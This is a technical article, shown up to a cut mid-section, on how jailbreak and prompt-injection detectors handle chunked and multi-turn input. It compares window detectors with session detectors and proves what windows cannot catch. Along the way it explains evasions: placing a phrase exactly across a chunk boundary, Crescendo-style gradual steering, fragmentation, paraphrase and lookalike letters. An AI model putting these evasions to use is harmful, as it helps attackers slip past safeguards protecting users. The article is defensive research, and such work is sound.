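# Sliding windows and session memory in the detection of adversarial model inputs

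## What does a detector of streamed input read, and what does it remember?

An input detector is a program that examines text on its way into a large language model and estimates whether someone wrote it to make the model misbehave. Detectors mostly look for two kinds of misuse. In a jailbreak, the attacker tries to get around the model's safety training. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts hostile instructions in material that the model handles as part of a task, often a web page or an email from a third party.

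The detector is separate from the model it protects and usually far smaller. An application usually sends each prompt to the detector before passing it to the model, as Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes for its commercial screening service. The operator decides whether a detection blocks the prompt or is only logged. When the model acts as an agent, browsing or running tools for its user, the detector also has to check what the tools return. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a travel-planning agent whose detector scans each web page and drops any page in which it finds an injection.

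A detector rarely receives all of its text at once, so its designer must decide how much earlier text it should use. Some detectors classify a fixed length of recent text, and others keep a memory of the whole conversation. Even a very accurate classifier will miss an attack if the evidence lies outside the text or memory available to it.

### How input arrives in pieces

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Google Cloud estimates that a token is about four characters long. A chunk is a piece of a longer text that arrives or is processed as one block. A turn is one message in a conversation, from either the user or the model. A session is all the turns in a conversation from its start until the system resets the context.

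Live speech is the clearest example of streamed input. The service described in OpenAI's *Realtime transcription* sends fragments of text, some as short as a single word, while the audio is still arriving, then sends a complete transcript. The relay program in LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* waits for the complete transcript of each turn, checks it, and holds back the model's answer until the check finishes. Without that hold, the check could come too late, because a transcript can arrive after the reply has begun, according to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*. The model works from the audio, while a separate speech recogniser writes the transcript, and OpenAI notes that the two may diverge. The detector may therefore check slightly different words from the ones the model acted on.

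Typed text can come in chunks too, when an application passes it through a gateway before all of it has arrived. Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* describes two modes. Buffered mode collects all the chunks and examines them together, up to a token limit. Real-time mode has no such limit, but it processes each chunk separately as it arrives, so it may never examine the whole of a phrase that is split between two chunks.

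A long document may arrive complete but exceed the detector's input limit, in which case the operator cuts it into segments. A conversation arrives as a stream of turns, and practice differs on how much of it the detector reads. Google Cloud tells developers to submit only the user's latest message. The widely used OpenAI chat interface makes it easy to include the history, because the server keeps nothing between requests and every request carries the full conversation so far. *vLLM Semantic Router*, a 2026 paper on software that directs requests to different models, relies on this to score every earlier user message.

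### A window detector

A window is the stretch of text that a detector scores at once. In a window detector, every score depends only on a fixed number of consecutive tokens or turns. The stride is how far the window moves at each step, and the overlap is how many tokens two neighbouring windows share. If the window is W tokens long and the stride s is no larger than W, the overlap is W − s. An aggregation rule combines the window scores into one verdict, for example by taking the highest.

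For example, a detector might be meant to flag any text containing both "copper" and "kettle". It gives a window half a point for each of the two words and raises the alarm when the score reaches one point. The text is "Put the copper lid back on the old kettle now", where each word is one token. The window holds four tokens, and the stride is two.

| Tokens | Text in the window | Score |
|---|---|---|
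| 1–4 | Put the copper lid | 0.5 |
| 3–6 | copper lid back on | 0.5 |
| 5–8 | back on the old | 0 |
| 7–10 | the old kettle now | 0.5 |

The highest score is 0.5, so the text passes although both words are there. A seven-token window moving one token at a time would have caught both words in tokens 3 to 9. Adding the scores instead of taking the highest gives 1.5 and an alarm, but that alarm doesn't depend on both words being present. If the text had said "pan" instead of "kettle", the sum would still have reached 1, because "copper" falls in two overlapping windows and counts twice.

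Prompt Guard 2, a free classifier from Meta, is a widely used window detector. The model card for the larger of its two versions, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, gives a window of 512 tokens, or roughly 2,000 characters of English. The card advises developers to split longer text into segments and scan them in parallel, so no segment's score can depend on another segment. The classifier looks only for explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, and it labels these malicious whether or not the request is harmful.

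That advice doesn't cover how far the segments should overlap or how to combine their scores. A wrapper for the first Prompt Guard, DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*, takes the highest score from all chunks. F5's *Prompt Guard*, an experimental component for a network gateway, uses chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and by default overlaps them by half, so that an injection at the edge of one chunk also falls inside the next. The overlap adds computing time. A document of 5,120 tokens needs 10 windows of 512 tokens without overlap and 19 with F5's default.

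Windows can also be measured in turns. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) scores a window ending at each user turn and covering a fixed number of user turns, then keeps the highest score in the conversation. This works as a logical OR, since one suspicious window is enough to flag the conversation. The paper's reason for using the maximum is that one successful jailbreak turn already counts as a failure.

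### A session detector

In a session detector, the score can depend on anything earlier in the session, through stored text or a stored state. State is whatever the detector keeps from one step to the next. In the copper kettle example, the state needs only two yes-or-no entries, "copper seen" and "kettle seen", which both start at no. The first changes to yes at token 3. The second changes at token 9, and the detector then raises the alarm. It would still do so if a thousand messages separated the two words.

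Storing the full text keeps everything but takes more space as the conversation grows. A compact state stays small, but its designer must know in advance what will matter. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) uses a compact state that tracks a few quantities from turn to turn, including how far the topic has drifted, what the conversation has disclosed so far and whether the model's refusals are softening.

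A detector with access to the whole history is still a window detector, not a session detector, if it scores each message separately. The router in *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) compares each user message with stored examples of jailbreaks and of harmless requests, and takes the highest score in the conversation. Since each score depends on one message, its window is one turn. It will catch a conversation with a suspicious message much earlier on, even when the latest one is innocuous. The paper presents it as a defence against escalation in which every message appears benign, but it can detect such an attack only if at least one message is measurably closer to the jailbreak examples than to the harmless ones.

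Limiting a detector's window is different from limiting its memory. The kettle detector has only two bits of memory but unlimited reach. Theorists have studied the reverse case, in which the reach is limited but the memory needed can be large. In the sliding window model, described in *Automata theory on sliding windows* (2017), an algorithm reads a stream of symbols and must decide at every moment whether the last n symbols form a pattern of a given kind. *Low-Latency Sliding Window Algorithms for Formal Languages* (2022) reports that for regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise, the memory needed either stays constant, grows with the logarithm of n, or grows in proportion to n.

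A stream made of the letters a and b shows all three, here with n = 512:

- "Is the newest letter an a?" takes one bit.
- "Is there an a in the window?" takes about ten bits, enough to record how long ago the last a came.
- "Is the oldest letter in the window an a?" takes 512 bits, because every letter will be the oldest in its turn and the algorithm must still know it then.

A detector needs only one bit of memory to record whether the symbol "a" has appeared at any time in the session, but a detector that reads only a fixed-length window can't determine this. These results concern exact recognition of symbol patterns, and learned classifiers are less exact. Still, they show that an operator who refuses to store conversations can run some session detectors, because a few bits of state need not contain any of the text.

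### Where the evidence lies

Three threats make different demands on a detector. The simplest is a contiguous phrase split across two chunks, with "copper" at the end of one and "kettle" at the start of the next. A detector that reads each chunk separately can miss the phrase because neither chunk contains all of it. Overlapping windows fix this if the overlap is long enough for one window to contain the whole phrase.

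Fragmentation spreads the parts of one disallowed request over separate places in the input. The ten-word text above is a small example, and the parts can also be in different turns. Overlapping the windows does not help when the parts are too far apart to fit in one window. The detector then needs a longer window or a memory, and it must also recognise that the parts belong together.

Gradual steering moves a conversation towards a disallowed result through steps that each look acceptable. Suppose a household assistant may raise the heating by at most three degrees in an evening, and a guest asks eight times for one degree more. Each request is harmless on its own, and any window of three turns contains a rise of three degrees, which the rule allows. Only a running total reveals the breach, at the fourth request. The best-known form of steering is Crescendo, which *Great, Now Write an Article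 About That* (2024) introduced as a conversation that starts innocuously and uses the model's own replies to move gradually towards the forbidden result.

Microsoft, whose researchers discovered Crescendo, found that its standard prompt filter could not detect the attack's intent, because no single prompt was a threat and keywords were not enough. *SpecGuard* (2026) also describes multi-turn attacks as spreading their intent over the dialogue, so that no single message contains it. Microsoft gave its existing detectors the whole prior conversation to read, without improving the detectors themselves, and reports that Crescendo became significantly less effective, though it gives no figures.

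### How to measure a detector

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if its score is above a threshold set by the operator. Recall is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Suppose four attacks score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless inputs score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags three of the four attacks and one of the five harmless inputs, so recall is 75% and the false-positive rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the false-positive rate to 0% but also cuts recall to 50%.

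ROC-AUC (or AUC) is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input. It does not depend on the threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the example, the four attacks score higher than 5, 5, 4 and 3 of the five harmless inputs. That is 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUC is 0.85.

A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks when its false-alarm rate is kept low. On a private benchmark, Meta measured an AUC of 0.987 for the first Prompt Guard and 0.998 for the larger version of Prompt Guard 2. With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless prompts trigger an alarm, recall was 21.2% for the first and 97.5% for the second. (Chennabasappa and colleagues print .98 instead of .998, apparently a dropped digit, since the rest of that row agrees.) At that setting, a service with a million harmless prompts a day would still raise 10,000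 false alarms, and few operators could accept many more.

Results also depend heavily on the test set. Mozilla.ai, which documents a collection of such detectors, reports in *Prompt Guard 2* that it measured recall of 97% on one set of attacks and a false-positive rate of about 3% on a set of harmless prompts. On a third, mixed set, the F1 score was only 0.24. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks. The narrow target of Prompt Guard 2 may explain part of the low score, since some texts that the classifier was never meant to flag will count as misses if the test set uses a broader definition of injection.

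The false-alarm rate per window also differs from the rate per text. A document of 10,000 tokens spans 20 windows of 512 tokens. If each window had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm and the detector used the highest window score, a harmless document of this length would be flagged with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The true figure is probably lower because windows from the same document resemble one another, but a threshold that suits short prompts can still produce too many false alarms on long ones.

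## Can a sliding window catch a phrase split across chunks?

A sliding window always catches a split phrase if the phrase is at most one token longer than the overlap between neighbouring windows. Whether it catches a longer phrase depends on where the phrase starts. This assumes that the detector recognises the phrase whenever a single window contains all of it. A learned classifier is less predictable, since it may recognise an attack from half of its text or miss a complete one among many harmless words.

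### The containment condition

Suppose each window is w tokens long, a new window starts every s tokens, and the phrase has L tokens. If any window contains the whole phrase, the last window that starts at or before the phrase's first token does, because earlier windows end sooner and later ones miss the start of the phrase. If the phrase starts r tokens after that window does, the window contains the whole phrase when r + L ≤ w.

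The offset r ranges from 0 to s − 1. In the worst case, r = s − 1, and the phrase fits only if L ≤ w − s + 1. The overlap is w − s, so the longest phrase guaranteed to fit is one longer than the overlap.

A longer phrase can still fit if it starts early enough in the window. The detector misses it when its offset r is greater than w − L, which is true of L − 1 − (w − s) of the s possible offsets. Since w − s is the overlap, the detector misses the phrase at a fraction (L − 1 − overlap)/s of start positions. A phrase longer than w never fits in a window.

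In the "copper" and "kettle" example, windows of four tokens with a stride of two overlap by two tokens, so any phrase of up to three tokens is guaranteed to fit inside a window. The four-token phrase "the old copper kettle" fits only if it starts where a window starts, so the detector misses it at half of all positions.

The same formulas apply to windows of 512 tokens, the length that Prompt Guard 2 accepts:

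- With a stride of 256, every phrase of up to 257 tokens lies whole in some window. The detector misses a 300-token phrase at 43 of 256 positions, or 17%.
- With a stride of 512, there is no overlap and the guarantee covers a single token. The detector misses an eight-token phrase at 7 of 512 positions, or 1.4%.

A miss rate of 1.4% would be tolerable if phrases fell at random positions, but the sender chooses the position. A sender who knows the window length and can count tokens can cause a miss every time by putting exactly 508 tokens before the eight-token phrase, so that four of its tokens fall in the first window and four in the second.

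Suricata, a program that inspects network traffic for attacks, had the same problem with its default chunk of 2,560 bytes. Leblond's *Randomize stream chunk size* proposed varying the size at random by up to 10% either way, so that the sender would not know where within a 512-byte range the cut falls. Suricata's *Inspection of raw stream data* says the program now does this by default.

Randomising brings the sender's chance of splitting the phrase back to roughly the average rate. An eight-byte phrase has seven places where a cut could split it, so the chance is again about 1.4% per attempt. That is still too high if the sender can keep trying, because the chance of at least one split over 100 independent attempts is about 75%. An overlap of seven bytes would eliminate the risk for this phrase.

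### What gateways guarantee by default

F5's AI Gateway, which sits between applications and the models they call, has several detectors that split text into chunks. They include an English-only injection detector, which F5's *Prompt Injection* does not label experimental; a classifier of unsafe topics, which F5's *Content Guard* labels experimental; and Prompt Guard, which is also experimental. All three overlap their chunks by half by default.

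NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit applies the same idea to the model's output. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the toolkit collects 200 new tokens, puts the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk in front of them, and checks all 250. The window is therefore 250 tokens long and the stride is 200.

| Detector and setting | Window | Overlap | Longest phrase guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
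| F5 Prompt Guard, default | 512 tokens | 256 | 257 tokens |
| F5 Prompt Injection, default | 128 tokens | 64 | 65 tokens |
| F5 Content Guard, default | 4,096 characters | 2,048 | 2,049 characters |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails, default | 250 tokens | 50 | 51 tokens |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails, low-latency example | 70 tokens | 20 | 21 tokens |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails, safety-first example | 375 tokens | 75 | 76 tokens |

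Neither company publishes the figures in the last column, which follow from the containment condition. According to Prompt Guard's documentation, the overlap "ensures" that the detector will still capture an injection at the edge of a chunk. That is true for injections of up to 257 tokens. For Prompt Injection the limit is only 65 tokens, which is two or three sentences (about 260 characters, at four per token). An injection hidden in a web page can easily be longer, although a classifier may well recognise it from the part that falls in one window.

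Developers can also end up with much smaller values. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.rails.llm.buffer* lists separate defaults of 10 new tokens and 5 carried over for the code that manages NeMo's buffer. If a developer creates the buffer directly and leaves these unchanged, only phrases of up to six tokens are guaranteed to appear whole in a chunk. F5 lets operators set the overlap to zero.

NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* advises that chunks of 128 tokens give a faster response than chunks of 200 to 256, but risk missing violations that span several chunks. Under the formula, the guarantee stays at 51 tokens with smaller chunks because it depends only on the overlap, but misses become more frequent for phrases longer than that. For a 60-token phrase, the share of bad positions rises from 9 in 200 (4.5%) to 9 in 128 (7%).

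A larger overlap requires more computation. F5 permits any overlap up to one token less than the chunk. With 512-token chunks, that maximum would guarantee that every phrase of up to 512 tokens appears whole in at least one chunk, but a 5,120-token document would need 4,609 runs of the classifier, compared with 19 at the default overlap.

### Keeping the state between chunks

A detector that looks for exact phrases can catch one split across chunks, without rereading anything, by using a finite automaton. This is a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves to the next state according to the token it reads. For a single phrase, the state can be how many of the phrase's opening words the most recent text matches.

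Suppose the phrase is "tick tock tick ding", and the text "tick tock tick tock tick ding" arrives in two chunks of three words. The phrase starts at the third word, so the first chunk ends with the phrase's first word.

| Chunk | Word read | Beginning of the phrase matched | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tick | tick | 1 |
| 1 | tock | tick tock | 2 |
| 1 | tick | tick tock tick | 3 |
| 2 | tock | tick tock | 2 |
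| 2 | tick | tick tock tick | 3 |
| 2 | ding | tick tock tick ding | 4, alarm |

At the end of the first chunk, the detector stores the number 3 because it has matched the first three words of "tick tock tick ding". The next word is "tock" instead of "ding". The last two words, "tick tock", are also the first two words of the phrase, so the detector falls back to state 2 instead of 0. It raises the alarm two words later, after "tick ding". A detector that began the second chunk in state 0 would reach state 1 at "tick", return to 0 at "ding" and miss the phrase.

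The Aho–Corasick algorithm, published in 1975, does this for a list of phrases at once. It merges the phrases into a tree in which phrases that start with the same words share a branch. Each point in the tree is a state, and it links to the state the detector falls back to when the next word doesn't match. A list of 10,000 phrases of ten words each needs at most 100,001 states, so the detector can store its position between chunks in 17 bits.

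Splitting the text into chunks doesn't change the result, because the detector's state after each word depends only on that word and the previous state. The detector passes through the same six states whether the six words above arrive together or one at a time.

For a plain list of phrases, the automaton gives the same alarms as a window that is the length of the longest phrase and moves one token at a time. It takes less compute because it reads each token only once. Some patterns have no maximum length, such as "copper, then any text on the same line, then kettle". No fixed overlap is enough for these, because the text in between can always be longer than the overlap. The automaton only has to store that it has found "copper" and that the line has not ended.

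### Blocking the chunk that completes a pattern

Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, applied carried state to the text a model streams to its user. The system has to decide on each chunk before sending it, because it can't take back text the user has already received. Frost acknowledges that such automata are old. The paper's contribution is a proof that, for a particular kind of policy, they give the right decision at every chunk boundary.

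A policy in Frost's system is an ordered list of families, each made up of two patterns. The patterns are regular expressions (formulas that describe sets of strings), restricted to a small set of features with fixed rules for ASCII characters. A family triggers when both of its patterns have appeared in the text so far, at any distance from each other. The system then withholds the current chunk and ends the stream. If two families trigger at the same boundary, the first on the list determines the label of the block.

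The proof shows that this system makes the same decisions as a slow reference method that stores the whole text and searches it again from the beginning after each chunk. For every policy of this kind, every finite text and every way of splitting it into chunks, the decisions match at each chunk boundary up to and including the first decision to block.

Word boundaries make it harder to match a phrase across chunks. In Frost's public example, one family looks for the separate words "color" and "shape". If a chunk ends with "color", the next chunk may begin with "s" and make the word "colors". The system therefore treats a match at the end of a chunk as provisional until the next character shows whether the word has ended. When the chunks are "color", "s ", "color " and "shape", the system drops the first match, confirms the second at the space, and withholds the fourth chunk.

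The system withholds that chunk even though the next letter might have been another "s". The same text can therefore get different verdicts depending on where it is cut. "color shapes" passes if it arrives whole, but the system blocks it if the cut comes before the final "s". The reference method would do the same, so this doesn't contradict the proof, but Frost's description of the policy as "chunk-invariant" is too strong for such cases. A cut can add a block of this sort but can't cause a miss, because the decision at the last boundary is based on the entire text.

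The system does not wait for later text, so the only delay is computing time. When 16,384 characters arrived 64 at a time, it took a median of 30.2 milliseconds in total, or about 0.12 milliseconds per chunk. Searching the whole text again after each chunk with Python's built-in search took 96.6 milliseconds. With 512-character chunks, the built-in search was faster, at 12.4 milliseconds against 29.4, because it ran only 32 times instead of 256. Doubling the length of the text roughly doubles the time for carrying state between chunks and quadruples it for repeated searching.

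Frost also tested two separately written versions of the program against the reference method, using the real policy on 101,653 cases and a public substitute on 100,345, and found no mismatches. The proof and these tests show that the program enforces its policy correctly. They do not measure how much harmful text the policy catches, and the real policy has only four families. Frost founded the company that sells the system, and nobody outside the company had reproduced the results when the paper appeared.

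Most of this also applies to input, since the automaton works the same way whoever wrote the text. There is usually less pressure to decide early, because an application can hold a typed prompt until the check is complete. Waiting for the end of the message also avoids the "color shapes" problem. When the whole prompt is available, a single ordinary search is enough, because an exact search has no 512-token limit. Carried state is useful when input arrives in pieces, as in live speech, or when a phrase may continue from one message to the next. In the second case, the operator must keep the state between turns instead of resetting it with each request.

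The operator must also keep each stream's state separate and not change the policy while a stream is running. In Frost's system, a stream that moves between the two versions of the program has to restart from a stored copy of the text. An operator who chose carried state to avoid storing conversations would lose that benefit.

### Waiting for the end of a sentence

A learned classifier has no such compact state unless its designers build one in. One alternative is to cut the text at sentence boundaries. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds a model's output in a buffer until a sentence is complete, and releases the sentence only after a classifier has checked it. The classifier reads the user's request and the whole reply up to that point, so a phrase that spans two sentences isn't lost. Other guards judge every token with the whole context available, but Yu and colleagues argue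 that a half-finished sentence often carries too little meaning for a stable verdict.

They tested the guard on five sets of model replies. On average, it detected 90.5% of the unsafe replies within the first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of the safe ones at some point. The rate of wrong flags varied widely, reaching 15.2% on one set. On the set the researchers built, which includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer, the guard flagged about 55% of the unsafe replies at the first sentence and 90% by the second. Some of the first sentences it didn't flag were probably harmless, but a user would have received any that were harmful.

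The buffer adds little delay because the model writes the next sentence while the classifier checks the current one. An average reply had 16 pieces of about ten tokens, and each check took 36 milliseconds. If the model had to pause for every check, the delay would be 576 milliseconds. At 160 tokens per second, ten tokens take 62.5 milliseconds to write, which is longer than the check, so only the final check adds delay. The added delay was 36 milliseconds at speeds from 20 to 160 tokens per second and 102.5 milliseconds at 320. These figures come from a simulation that replayed stored replies, not from a live service.

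Yu and colleagues did not test the method on input, where the sender controls the punctuation and could write a very long passage without ending a sentence. The buffer would then need a maximum length, and the sender could predict where the text would be cut. A predictable cut would matter less than it does with separate windows, as long as the classifier still read everything before the cut.

### Network detectors met the problem first

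Computers send data across a network in packets, and an attack that a detector would recognise in one packet may arrive spread over several. The attack still works because the receiving computer puts the pieces back together, but the detector misses it unless the detector reassembles them too. According to Suricata's documentation, 100 bytes can arrive in 2⁹⁹ ways even if they come in order, since each of the 99 gaps between bytes may or may not be a cut.

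The solution was stream reassembly, which rebuilds the data in order before searching it. It took time to become reliable. When Ptacek and Newsham tested four commercial detectors in 1998, none reassembled fragments correctly.

However, the detector and the receiver may reassemble the same packets differently. If two packets have the same position in the stream but contain different data, some computers keep the first and others the second, and the detector can't determine which one the receiver will use. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed placing a traffic normaliser in front of the detector and receiver to rewrite ambiguous traffic so that it can be reassembled in only one way. Their prototype processed 100,000 packets per second.

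The comparison with language models is closest on this second point. One example is the speech transcript that differs from the audio, and another is a detector that removes unusual characters before scoring the text. If the operator normalises the text for the detector, the model should receive the normalised version too.

Handley and colleagues warned that some forms of normalising break legitimate uses of the network, including a common tool for tracing the route packets take. Similarly, a gateway that replaces every letter resembling a Latin one would damage ordinary text in Greek or Russian.

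Carrying state between chunks creates risks in conversations as well as in network traffic. An attacker can open enough connections to exhaust a detector's memory, and a detector that only watches traffic may then miss an attack. A device in the traffic's path can refuse connections instead, but attackers may exploit that to cut off legitimate users. A restart also erases the detector's record of open connections, and Handley and colleagues pointed out that a patient attacker can keep a connection open until the detector restarts. A session detector that keeps its state only in memory has the same weakness in a long conversation.

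### What exact matching misses

A detector that carries state between chunks will find every phrase on its list wherever the text is split, but only in the listed wording and spelling. An attacker can paraphrase the request to avoid all the listed words. The operator can add phrases, but the possible wordings are practically unlimited, and broader patterns also match more harmless text.

Altered spelling is easier to deal with, up to a point. Frost's system ignores case but does no other normalisation, so it misses phrases written with lookalike letters from other alphabets or with the wide Latin letters used in East Asian text. Normalising the text before the search would catch many of these. But each added step changes what the patterns match, and Frost notes that the proof and the tests would have to be redone.

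Tokenisation can cause a detector to miss a word even when the sender has not altered it. Language models and classifiers divide text into tokens in different ways, and the same word can produce different tokens depending on the characters around it. If a gateway tokenises each chunk separately and a cut falls inside "kettle", the detector may receive tokens for "ket" and "tle" that never occur when the word is whole. A matcher that compares tokens would then miss the word even though it carries state from one chunk to the next. Comparing characters avoids this problem, as does joining the chunks before tokenising them.

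A learned classifier can recognise many paraphrases and misspellings, but the containment condition still applies when it reads one window at a time. Phrase length is measured in the detector's own tokens, and unusual spellings tend to produce more of them. By default, NeMo Guardrails guarantees containment for phrases of up to 51 tokens, so a phrase that takes 50 tokens in ordinary spelling loses that guarantee if a respelling adds two.

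## Which patterns can no bounded window detect, whatever its length?

No fixed-length window can reliably enforce a rule about things that may lie any distance apart. Overlapping windows can catch a phrase that would otherwise be split between two windows, but they can't reliably enforce a rule such as "copper and kettle must not both appear", because any amount of text may separate the two words. Windows fail in the same way on rules about the order of two things or how often something occurs. The proofs apply to any classifier, however accurate it is on the text inside its window.

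In the examples below, A and B are the two parts that matter and x is ordinary text. Each letter stands for one token, though it could also stand for one turn of a conversation. The window holds w tokens and moves one token at a time.

### Two parts that are each harmless

Suppose A and B are each acceptable alone but not together. Take a window of four tokens and three streams of twelve:

- xxxAxxxxBxxx breaks the rule.
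- xxxAxxxxxxxx is harmless because it has only A.
- xxxxxxxxBxxx is harmless because it has only B.

No window of four tokens contains both A and B. Every window of the first stream that lacks B is identical to the window at the same place in the second stream, and every window that lacks A is identical to the one at the same place in the third. A classifier that reads only the window must give identical windows identical scores, so every score in the bad first stream also occurs in one of the two harmless streams. If the detector takes the highest score and flags the bad stream, it must also flag at least one of the harmless ones. This holds for any stride, because the matching windows are at the same place in each stream.

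The same reasoning limits how accurate a detector can be. Suppose 100 streams break the rule, each with A and B too far apart for one window, and each stream has two harmless copies, one with x in place of B and the other with x in place of A. Whenever the detector flags a bad stream, it also flags at least one of that stream's copies. A detector with 90% recall therefore flags at least 90 of the 200 copies, a false-positive rate of at least 45%. In general, the false-positive rate on such copies is at least half the recall.

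Adding the window scores instead of taking the highest works only if neither part occurs more than once. Suppose the rule also allows xxxAxxxxAxxx and xxxBxxxxBxxx, which each repeat one part and lack the other. Together, these two streams contain every window of the bad stream exactly twice, so the average of their sums equals the bad stream's sum. At least one of the two harmless streams therefore scores at least as high as the bad one.

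The kettle detector's two flags, here "A seen" and "B seen", enforce the rule exactly, no matter how often either part occurs. The two-pattern families in Frost's system work the same way.

### The same windows in a different order

Now suppose that B must not follow A, but A may follow B. The stream xxxAxxxxBxxx breaks this rule and xxxBxxxxAxxx obeys it. With a window of four tokens, each stream has nine windows:

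| Window | Place in xxxAxxxxBxxx (forbidden) | Place in xxxBxxxxAxxx (allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| xxxA | 1 | 6 |
| xxAx | 2 | 7 |
| xAxx | 3 | 8 |
| Axxx | 4 | 9 |
| xxxx | 5 | 5 |
| xxxB | 6 | 1 |
| xxBx | 7 | 2 |
| xBxx | 8 | 3 |
| Bxxx | 9 | 4 |

The two streams contain the same windows, each exactly once. The detector therefore produces the same nine scores for both streams, in a different order. The highest score, the sum, the average, the median and the number of scores above a threshold are the same. No rule that ignores the order of the scores can separate the two streams, even a rule that a second classifier learns from data.

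The same result holds for any window length w if each stream has w − 1 ordinary tokens before the first letter, w between the two letters and w − 1 after the second. Each stream is then 3w tokens long, and both contain the same 2w + 1 windows. For a window of 512 tokens, each stream has 1,536 tokens and 1,025 windows. If the window moves by more than one token at a time, the distance between the letters must also be a whole number of strides.

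A detector can use flags to tell whether A came before B if it checks them at every token. When B arrives, it raises an alarm if the flag for A is already set. As a finite automaton, this needs three states: no A yet, A seen, and alarm. Reading the flags only at the end of the stream doesn't work, because by then both are set whichever came first.

### More occurrences than the rule allows

Some requests are acceptable a few times but not many times. Suppose A may occur once. The stream xxxAxxxxAxxx breaks the rule and xxxAxxxxxxxx obeys it, but both contain the same five kinds of window of length four: xxxA, xxAx, xAxx, Axxx and xxxx, so their highest window scores are equal. The same problem arises for any limit of k occurrences, where k is at least one, because k + 1 occurrences far apart produce no kind of window that k occurrences don't. The heating example, in which a guest keeps asking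 for one degree more, is a counting rule with a limit of three.

Averaging window scores can make detection worse. If a window scores 1 when it contains A and 0 otherwise, the short harmless stream xxxAxxx averages 1, because all four of its windows contain A. The forbidden stream xxxAxxxxAxxx has more ordinary text, so only eight of its nine windows contain A, and its lower average of 0.89 makes it look safer.

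A sum does solve this problem. If each window scores 1 when its last token is A and 0 otherwise, the sum is the number of times A has occurred, provided the detector pads the start of the stream so that a window ends at every token. To enforce a limit of k, the detector has to distinguish the counts from 0 to k, which takes log₂(k + 1) bits, rounded up. That is two bits for a limit of three and ten bits for a limit of 1,000.

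### Repairs that depend on session state

The table shows which aggregation rules can enforce each limit when the occurrences are too far apart for one window.

| Rule | Highest score | Sum of scores | Flags | Memory that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not both A and B | No | Only if neither part is repeated | Yes | Two bits |
| B must not follow A | No | No | Only if checked at every token | Three states |
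| At most k occurrences of A | No | Yes | No | log₂(k + 1) bits |

A detector that uses a sum or a set of flags is by definition a session detector, because its verdict depends on windows from any point in the session, even though its classifier reads one window at a time. A detector that takes the highest score doesn't need to store anything between windows, because it can stop at the first one above the threshold.

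The operator therefore has to keep the sum or the flags from one request to the next. A sum over only the most recent windows isn't enough. Twenty six-token windows, each starting one token after the last, cover 25 consecutive tokens, so a detector that adds their scores is still limited to a 25-token window.

These memory figures cover only the state, not the classifier that recognises A, which may need to be large if A can be worded in many ways. Extra rules need little memory by comparison. With 1,000 sensitive items, a policy might forbid up to 499,500 pairs, but 1,000 flags, or 125 bytes, are enough to record which items have occurred. The list of forbidden pairs is the same for every session, so it needs storing only once.

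### Where a small memory runs out

Some rules need more memory. Suppose the detector must raise an alarm when a later string exactly repeats an earlier one, and the sender may choose any earlier string of three letters, each either a or b. There are eight such strings. If two different earlier strings, such as "aab" and "aba", left the detector in the same state, it would give the same verdict when "aab" came next, and that verdict would be wrong in one of the two cases. The detector therefore needs eight different states, or three bits of memory.

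The memory needed grows in proportion to the length of the string, at one bit per letter for a text of this kind and almost 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. To recognise an arbitrary earlier passage of 512 tokens without error, the detector must store about 8,500 bits, or a little over a kilobyte. It could instead store a much shorter fingerprint of the passage, with a very small chance of a false match, but a fingerprint would not detect a paraphrase.

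A similar problem can arise in a conversation when a user defines a name in one message and later uses only the name. The detector can't judge the later message without the definition. No fixed set of flags covers every definition a user might write, so the detector probably has to keep the text, or at least a summary that preserves the definition.

A bounded window is therefore a stricter limit than a bounded memory. Any window detector that reports its highest score can run in a fixed amount of memory, because it only has to hold the last w tokens. The reverse isn't true. With the same vocabulary, a buffer of 512 tokens also takes about 8,500 bits, yet it can't enforce a conjunction that needs only two bits. The buffer holds only recent text, most of which is irrelevant to the rule.

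### What a longer window changes

A longer window increases the distance at which detection starts to fail. Tokens A and B, with g tokens between them, fit in one window of w tokens if w is at least g + 2. A window of 512 tokens therefore fails once 511 tokens separate A from B, and a window of 8,192 tokens fails at 8,191. The longer window catches every pair closer together than that, which may include most of the accidental ones. To evade it, a deliberate sender needs about 31,000 more characters of ordinary text than the shorter window requires.

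The failure disappears only when the window covers everything the model can read at once. A language model has a context limit, and once A drops out of the context, the model can't combine it with B either. A detector that reads the whole context at every step is in practice a session detector, and the proofs no longer apply to it. But many models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, and Prompt Guard 2 accepts 512. An application can also carry A past the model's limit by copying it into a summary or a saved note, and then the detector has to read that text too.

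### Locally testable languages

Researchers studied the limits of windows before language models existed. In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings, such as all the strings that a policy permits. In 1971, Robert McNaughton and Seymour Papert described languages that can be recognised from short pieces of a string alone. A language is locally testable if, for some length k, whether a string belongs to it depends only on which k-letter pieces the string contains, with the pieces at its beginning and end treated separately.

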